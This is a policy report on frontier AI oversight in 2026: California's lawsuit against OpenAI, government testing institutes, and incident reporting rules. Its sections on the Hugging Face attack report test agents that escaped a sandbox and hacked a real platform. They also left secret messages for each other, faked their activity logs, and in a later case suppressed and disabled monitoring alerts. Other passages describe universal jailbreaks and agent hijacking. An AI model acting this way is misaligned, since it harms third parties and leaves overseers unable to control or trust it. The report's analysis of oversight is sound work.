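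In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about incidents in cybersecurity tests, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress also criticise the company's "unwillingness" to provide information they had requested. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in these tests and hacked real websites in three incidents. The members say that the earliest incident, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. They ask Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full.

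### GovAI's study of biological risk reporting

The problems at Anthropic and the gaps in OpenAI's framework fit the findings of GovAI's October study of biological risk under the EU AI Act. For the study, experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity worked out how developers could meet requirements that the Code states only in general terms. The study found that companies' evaluations are hard to compare, that attention to trusted-access programmes is uneven, and that outsiders can see little of how developers monitor, escalate and respond to biological risks before and after release.

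The study makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access programmes;
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release;
- report how well safeguards work and how well they withstand attempts at biological misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report in a standard format how much a model helps with biological tasks.

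Linking thresholds to responses would fix a weakness in OpenAI's public framework, because readers could then see what OpenAI must do at Tier 2 and check whether it did so. Standard reports on safeguards would replace phrases such as "still generally trigger" with results that readers could compare across companies, provided that the safeguards were tested against similar attacks.

Monitoring is harder to judge from published documents, although there is some evidence. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to measure how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the report includes cases in which scientific researchers used Anthropic's models to develop biological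 weapons.

These cases show that monitoring can find serious misuse, but not what share of it monitoring finds. A developer could estimate that share by having testers pose as attackers through every means of access to the model, including those reserved for contractors and vetted users, and reporting how many of the testers it caught.

Some of GovAI's recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing guidance or revising the Code. GovAI notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses other ways of complying, so such changes could also affect companies that have not signed it.

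### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Developers have sometimes held models back without an order from a regulator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several such decisions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. The most relevant was a pause on the general release of new frontier models until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes that passage and Amodei's statement that Anthropic had also limited internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

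Anthropic separately delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, makes clear that the six-week delay applies to training and does not affect the models already available, although Johnson describes it as a delay to a public release. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment. No safety incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

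The pause on releases is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on doubts about its own safeguards. Amodei called the delays costly, and described six weeks as "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem to mind.

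The EU Code required Anthropic to wait if the weak classifiers kept it from determining that the risks were acceptable, so the pause may not have been entirely optional. Amodei presented the pause as the company's own approach and gave no measurable standard for the classifiers in the explanation Johnson quotes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the classifiers fell short and will find it hard to check whether they are good enough when Anthropic resumes releases.

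The evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed in the company may be of some help. METR, SecureBio and Accenture have "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. They could examine the classifiers and the monitoring directly instead of relying on a report, but Anthropic still decides when to release a model.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also depends on employees' willingness to answer questions, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely they can. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

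The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its AI agents hacked the platform Hugging Face in July. He said talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

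OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information the researchers had mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect details such as how a jailbreak works, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI enforced such a rule or punished them for being too open.

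METR still published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors.

The rules give little clear protection to employees who talk to external evaluators. SB 53's whistleblower rules do not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, and the EU Code's ban on retaliation protects the evaluators but not the employees. A company that has signed the Code must give its external evaluators adequate information, but it can largely control which employees provide it and what they may say.

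## Enforcement in California and the lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Bonta announced the suit in a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). This is the first large case in which California has challenged a frontier developer's account of its own safeguards, and it concerns how OpenAI tested its models rather than how it released them.

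### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. To see their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the open internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test answers.

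Hundreds of AI agents took part, each a copy of a model working through a task with little supervision. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later investigated. According to the summary of their report in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

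Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. The agents had reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Switching off the filters is common in capability tests, but in this case it left only the sandbox and OpenAI's monitoring between a capable attacker and the internet, and both failed.

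### From investigation to lawsuit

Other states acted before California. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

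Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and, on 30 September, served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence before any lawsuit. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that the office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law. The lawsuit followed less than seven weeks after the subpoena.

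The subpoena could cover questions that the independent review left out. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to reviewing 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, people outside the company still know little about what OpenAI knew and when, and much of the state's case depends on this.

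According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If that is accurate, Bonta sued without having seen most of OpenAI's internal records. The lawsuit may give the state access to more of them, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

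### What the state alleges

The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", which means it believes them but has not yet proved them. OpenAI has acknowledged some of the underlying facts:

| Subject | What OpenAI has acknowledged or said | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Experimental models bypassed the controls that isolated them and compromised Hugging Face's systems. | The attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. |
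| Warning signs | It detected irregular activity in May. | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. |
| Other incidents | It has published a technical report and notified affected organisations. | It told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. |
| Safety promises | It takes the problem seriously and has strengthened its safeguards. | Its assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misled customers and the public. |

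The gap between 80 and 27 may be less damning than it looks, because some of the undisclosed incidents could be trivial, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it was not supposed to visit. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell without details of each incident, which Bonta says the company refused to provide.

The allegation about safety promises comes closest to testing a developer's claims. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. A court can compare those assurances with what OpenAI's staff knew at the time. This is easier than deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because the escape has already happened.

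Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under SB 53, such a failure is a violation only if the policy is part of the company's published framework.

### Why the state relied on older laws

The title page of the complaint cites two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also describes the case as based on these two laws. SB 53 could still play a part, even though the title page does not cite it, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice.

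Both older laws give the state advantages over SB 53. To show a fraudulent practice, the state generally has to prove only that the public was likely to be deceived, whereas SB 53 has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The older laws also allow a court to order changes, and SB 53 does not.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public, return money it improperly obtained, and give up profits from the violations. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

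The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation and both defendants were liable, the penalties would come to

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000,

less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If the court instead counted each of 100,000 people who had received a misleading assurance, the same calculation would give $500 million. California courts have sometimes counted misleading communications one by one, so the claim about OpenAI's promises could cost it far more than the claim about its sandbox.

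A court order could matter more than the money. California courts treat an interference as a public nuisance only if it is substantial and unreasonable, and they usually judge whether it is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. New York's legislature removed a ban on "unreasonable" risk from the RAISE Act before courts could interpret the ban. A California judge may now have to decide a similar question about OpenAI's testing without any AI-specific standard to apply.

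### OpenAI's answer and a second lawsuit

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the state's account of the subpoenas. In August, OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

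The complaint about being singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a common practice can still be unfair or a nuisance, and the state's claim that OpenAI misled people depends on OpenAI's own statements.

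In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). News reports up to that point mention no ruling and no formal answer from OpenAI in court, so the disputed allegations are not court findings.

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, brought a broader case days earlier. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies of building systems they cannot control. The Unfair Competition Law, unlike SB 53, lets private groups that have lost money or property seek a court order.

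Much of the nonprofits' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". If such statements help plaintiffs win, developers will have a reason to be less candid about risk. Bonta's case creates less of this incentive because it targets reassurances.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the attack

California's officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold". The law has four kinds of reportable incident:

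| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported harm on the scale the law requires |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but there was no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

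As the first three rows show, the main gap is that a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report it, as long as nobody is hurt. This gap was already visible when the law passed. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, in the San Francisco Public Press, includes the heading "Hacking of code: no harm, no need to report".

The fourth row is less clear than Snow's statement suggests. KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and the agents faked their logs without being asked to. The state could argue that this deception was reportable if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports,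 so officials may not have known about the logs.

A later discovery might fit the fourth category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally, not in a test, had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders cannot easily know whether OpenAI told the Office of Emergency Services, since reports to the Office are not public.

Soon after the attack, Senator Wiener defended SB 53 to KQED as "meaningful and impactful", though he did not consider the work finished. By September, he was telling Pho that the state should have adopted his vetoed bill, SB 1047, and that the attack "would have been covered" by it. His claim is plausible, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, even if no one was injured. However, OpenAI could have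 disputed that it had to report the attack, because the requirement covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and in his September order he asked officials to consider a wider definition of reportable incidents. ARI quotes Newsom as saying, while the bill was before him, that it "does a little, not enough". OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

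### What it would take to verify developers' claims

Bonta's case began with an attack that another company noticed. If a developer exaggerates how well its biological filters work and nobody is caught getting past them, there may be no incident to investigate, so routine checks would have to find the false claim.

Six days before the lawsuit, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Singer, Ziosi and others to building such checks. The guide treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. It recommends that California decide early which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident information by urgency.

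They also identify three areas that California will need to strengthen. The existing statutes give some idea of what each would require:

| Carnegie's aim | Law | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better evaluation and assessment of models | A duty to accept outside testing or audits, which California does not yet impose | Qualified evaluators, and officials who can judge their work | The model with and without its safeguards, and the test records |
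| Enough information about serious incidents | A wider definition of a critical safety incident, which only the Legislature can adopt | Analysts who can sort reports and follow them up | Activity logs and internal messages from before and after the incident |
| A response to AI that fully automates AI research | Power to act on risks from internal use, where SB 53 requires only summaries of the developer's own assessments | Specialists who can follow rapid changes in how models are built | Regular access inside the company, before any release |

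Wider incident reporting is probably the easiest of the three to achieve, because the state already has an office to receive the reports and mainly needs a new definition. It would still depend on developers noticing their own failures. OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, so even a duty to report within hours of discovery would not have produced an earlier warning.

Outside testing would address that weakness better, but it needs scarce experts. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The state faces strong competition for such people. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI.

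## Government testing institutes that cannot block a release

California has no right to test a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards removed, but only with the developers' permission. The Trump administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

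### Two offices without the power to refuse

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is now part of the Cabinet Office. It describes itself as a "mission-driven research organisation", and its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

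AISI, a research organisation inside a government department, can sign agreements and publish papers, but it would need a statute to compel a company to do anything, and it has none. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill.

The US centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. The department kept it there when the administration reorganised the centre in 2025. The centre's current tasks, listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making "voluntary agreements" with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks in areas such as cybersecurity,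 biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre is also industry's main contact in the government and represents the US against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Those last two tasks could make it awkward for the centre to tell an American company that its safeguards are too weak.

Neither country requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so a bad test result has no legal effect on the release. A company could promise in its agreement to wait for the government's assessment. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, which announced three agreements in May 2026, does not mention such a promise. It says the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements".

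Cybersecurity Dive reported in May that the US administration was considering mandatory reviews of all new models. The administration had begun to rethink its hands-off approach after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding software flaws. But the tests under the presidential order that followed in June are voluntary (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

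### Britain's promised law

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later there is no such law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finds that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It lists ten gaps, including no statutory powers over access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no evidence before release and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

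The committee praises AISI's work but says that AISI "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will learn of incidents, or that anything will happen when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants elected ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, and it recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

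In October the government announced a "suite of measures", as the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes them. Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that they include new arrangements for responding to incidents and some changes to legislation. Compulsory testing now looks unlikely. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that on 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

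The worry that developers would leave Britain is reasonable, because nearly all the leading ones are American or Chinese and Britain is a fairly small market. But the EU, a market several times larger, can already demand access to models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell there. This suggests, though it does not prove, that requiring access for testers alone would not drive them out of Britain. A power to block releases would be a bigger risk for them, but Parliament could require access without granting that power.

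### From the agreement to the release

Government testing of a model starts with an agreement with its developer. CAISI's predecessor signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research.

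To measure capability, testers need access to a version of the model without the usual refusals and filters. NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they don't always. OpenAI described unusually deep access in a September 2025 post about its work with both institutes. It gave AISI versions of its models without refusal training, prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policies on what the safeguards should block, and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack others separately.

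That kind of access saves testers a lot of time. An attacker who faces several layers of protection learns little from a blocked request, because any of the layers might have blocked it. A tester who can remove the layers one by one soon finds out which one is blocking the request. The testers still need enough time to use what they learn, and NIST's May announcement sets no minimum period.

The institute uses the unrestricted model to measure capability. Government testers have an advantage when the relevant knowledge is secret. A company can't easily write a realistic test of nuclear weapons design, because it isn't supposed to have the information needed to grade the answers. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

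The institute has to test safeguards separately, by putting them back and trying to get past them. The most useful result is usually a universal jailbreak, a method that works for nearly any harmful request in an area such as biology. Testers may also look for ways to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the web pages or documents it reads.

The findings then go privately to the developer. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers until the company fixed it, but secrecy also means that the public usually can't find out what the institute advised. The developer decides whether to repair the weakness, whether to let the testers try again, and whether to release the model in the meantime. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a Microsoft representative wrote that the company would apply what it learned "directly into how we design, test, and deploy AI", although nothing obliges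 it to do so.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total includes assessments made after release as well as before. It shows that developers cooperate, but NIST doesn't say how many of the evaluations examined safeguards, found a serious weakness or led to a repair, so the total can't be used to judge what that cooperation achieved.

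### What the institutes have published

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test of safeguards, it sent the models plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In another test, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

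Those gaps are too large to be an artifact of the method. But testing with a common technique measures resistance to a casual attacker, so a regulator can't infer from the 8% how well the American models would resist an expert. CAISI needed no agreement for this evaluation because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights.

In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its red team took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly. But AISI also reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and seven hours is not much for a determined group. Under the EU Code, companies should protect their model weights against outside attackers with about ten experienced professionals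 and several months to work.

The third result is a capability evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI published in April 2026. The model had to take over a simulated company network, an attack of 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack. But even one complete success is enough to undermine an inability argument.

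More recently, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of closed models. Two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the newer gap holds, it will take roughly half a year for a capability similar to a closed model's to become available without safeguards. That delay is useful, especially if defenders use it to repair their systems.

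The US centre now publishes less. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described how the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports on leading models. The centre still posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out later that month, on 16 June, but by November it had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The public record is therefore thinnest for the models that matter most here, the American ones that CAISI sees by agreement before anyone else.

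### Whether a finding has changed a release

There is decent evidence that companies fix the problems these institutes find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The two best-documented sets of cases come from the companies' own posts from September 2025.

OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. A skilled attacker could have combined them with a hijack of the agent to take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in the company's biological safeguards. Some led to engineering changes and others to further training of the filters.

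Anthropic reported that after government testers found a universal jailbreak its systems hadn't detected, it restructured part of its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of just blocking that one method. This counts in favour of the voluntary system, because the company could easily have done the minimum.

Both companies chose which cases to describe, however, and a company has little reason to write about a finding it ignored. Neither post describes a release that the company delayed or cancelled because of a government test. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT agent by testing it after release, so the quick repair protected existing users but did not affect the decision to launch. If a company overruled an institute's warning, the public would probably not find out, because the institute would have given the warning in private.

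Events in September 2026 show more directly that releases don't depend on AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official justified it by saying "they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. British testers could still have used the public versions, but with the safeguards on and after everyone else had access.

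The administration reversed its request within weeks, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the arrangement survived. But its weakness was that a third party could persuade both companies to stop, even after they had worked closely with AISI for years. People usually worry instead that a company itself will refuse.

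Political pressure can also restrict a release. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI in the summer to limit who could use GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve companies' releases. A government that can get a model restricted by asking has considerable power, whatever the law says. But such a request is a poor substitute for a rule, because outsiders can't tell whether a test result prompted it or what the company would have to show to have the restriction lifted.

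### Is testing without a veto worth having?

The main argument for the voluntary system is that it encourages companies to be candid. OpenAI let AISI read its monitoring model's reasoning and attack unfinished safeguards. A company would probably share less with an official who could use the material to block its product, and would have its lawyers review the material first. The voluntary system is also faster. OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT agent in a day, while the EU's AI Office, which can demand access, may need weeks of formal steps before it can require anything.

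The system has also attracted expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has brought strong technical staff into government at lower salaries than companies pay. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Good researchers may prefer finding flaws to preparing evidence for a court. Because safeguards change constantly, a tester who works with the company every month may learn more than an inspector who comes once with a legal order.

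Most of these advantages depend on the company wanting to know what the tests find. The company and the institute have the same interest when a filter needs a day's work, but their interests differ when the institute's advice is to wait six months while competitors release their own models. The voluntary system works best when the company can easily act on a finding, which is least likely for a model whose safety depends entirely on its safeguards.

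An institute that relies on a developer's goodwill also has a reason to soften its reports or keep them private, because it might lose access to the next model if it criticised the developer publicly. No public evidence shows that AISI or CAISI has done this, but it would be hard to detect. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, even without a veto, because the developer could no longer retaliate by withholding its models.

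Independence from the government matters too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that officials at the US centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News's version of the story adds that the centre has no permanent leader. Closer ties with the White House might give the centre's findings more weight, but they might also make it harder for the centre to contradict an administration that wanted a model released or restricted for other reasons.

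The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors they select. This is slightly unfair to AISI and CAISI, which no company selects or pays, but most of what the public can read about a new model's safeguards still comes from its developer. The Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". When a government institute doesn't publish its test results, the public has to place that same kind of faith in the institute.

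### When a test looks like approval

Customers may also read too much into a test. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated companies could treat a government test as a seal of inspection. When the White House finalised its voluntary cyber tests in August, an official did not immediately say how it would report the results or which measures it would use, according to Rozen. A bank told only that a model had been tested would know very little about the model.

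How much a clean result is worth depends on how hard the testers looked. Suppose half of all new filters have a serious weakness, and a team has a 10% chance of finding it on each working day. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the filter has the weakness anyway is as follows:

| Working days of testing | Chance of finding a weakness that exists | Chance that a filter with a clean result is weak |
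|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

After a week of testing, more than a third of the filters that "passed" would still have the weakness. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most of a company's own evaluations, which would cut that share to about one in nine. Both proportions are invented, but they show why an institute should publish how long it tested and with what access, even when it has to keep the weaknesses secret. Otherwise a developer can truthfully advertise that a government tested its model and let customers assume the testing was thorough.

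A veto would not solve this problem. If a regulator could block a model but didn't, it would seem to approve the model even more clearly, perhaps after an equally short test. A veto would, however, change who answers for the decision if the model later causes harm.

### The Paris Call

Governments have tried to widen voluntary testing by international agreement. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and a safety group complained that it has no enforcement power.

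"Where appropriate" could mean every model whose dangerous capabilities nobody can exclude, which would be a substantial commitment, or only the models a company finds it convenient to submit. A signatory could release a model of the first kind without an outside test and say that a test was not appropriate. The Call does not make anyone responsible for challenging that claim.

Signing may not be a good guide to which companies accept testing. Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign. Yet Google DeepMind had made its agreement with CAISI six months earlier, and the AI Security Institute lists an expanded research partnership with the company. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which already had agreements with CAISI, the promise of outside testing adds little unless the signatories settle who tests, what access the testers get and what happens when they find that a safeguard doesn't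 work.

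## The US order of June 2026 on early government access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to give the federal government access to their models most capable of hacking before other outsiders get them. The order instructs federal agencies and places no duties on developers.

The order's tests cover only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme even if it could help a beginner make a biological weapon. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety towards AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

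### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create the following arrangement:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.
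2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

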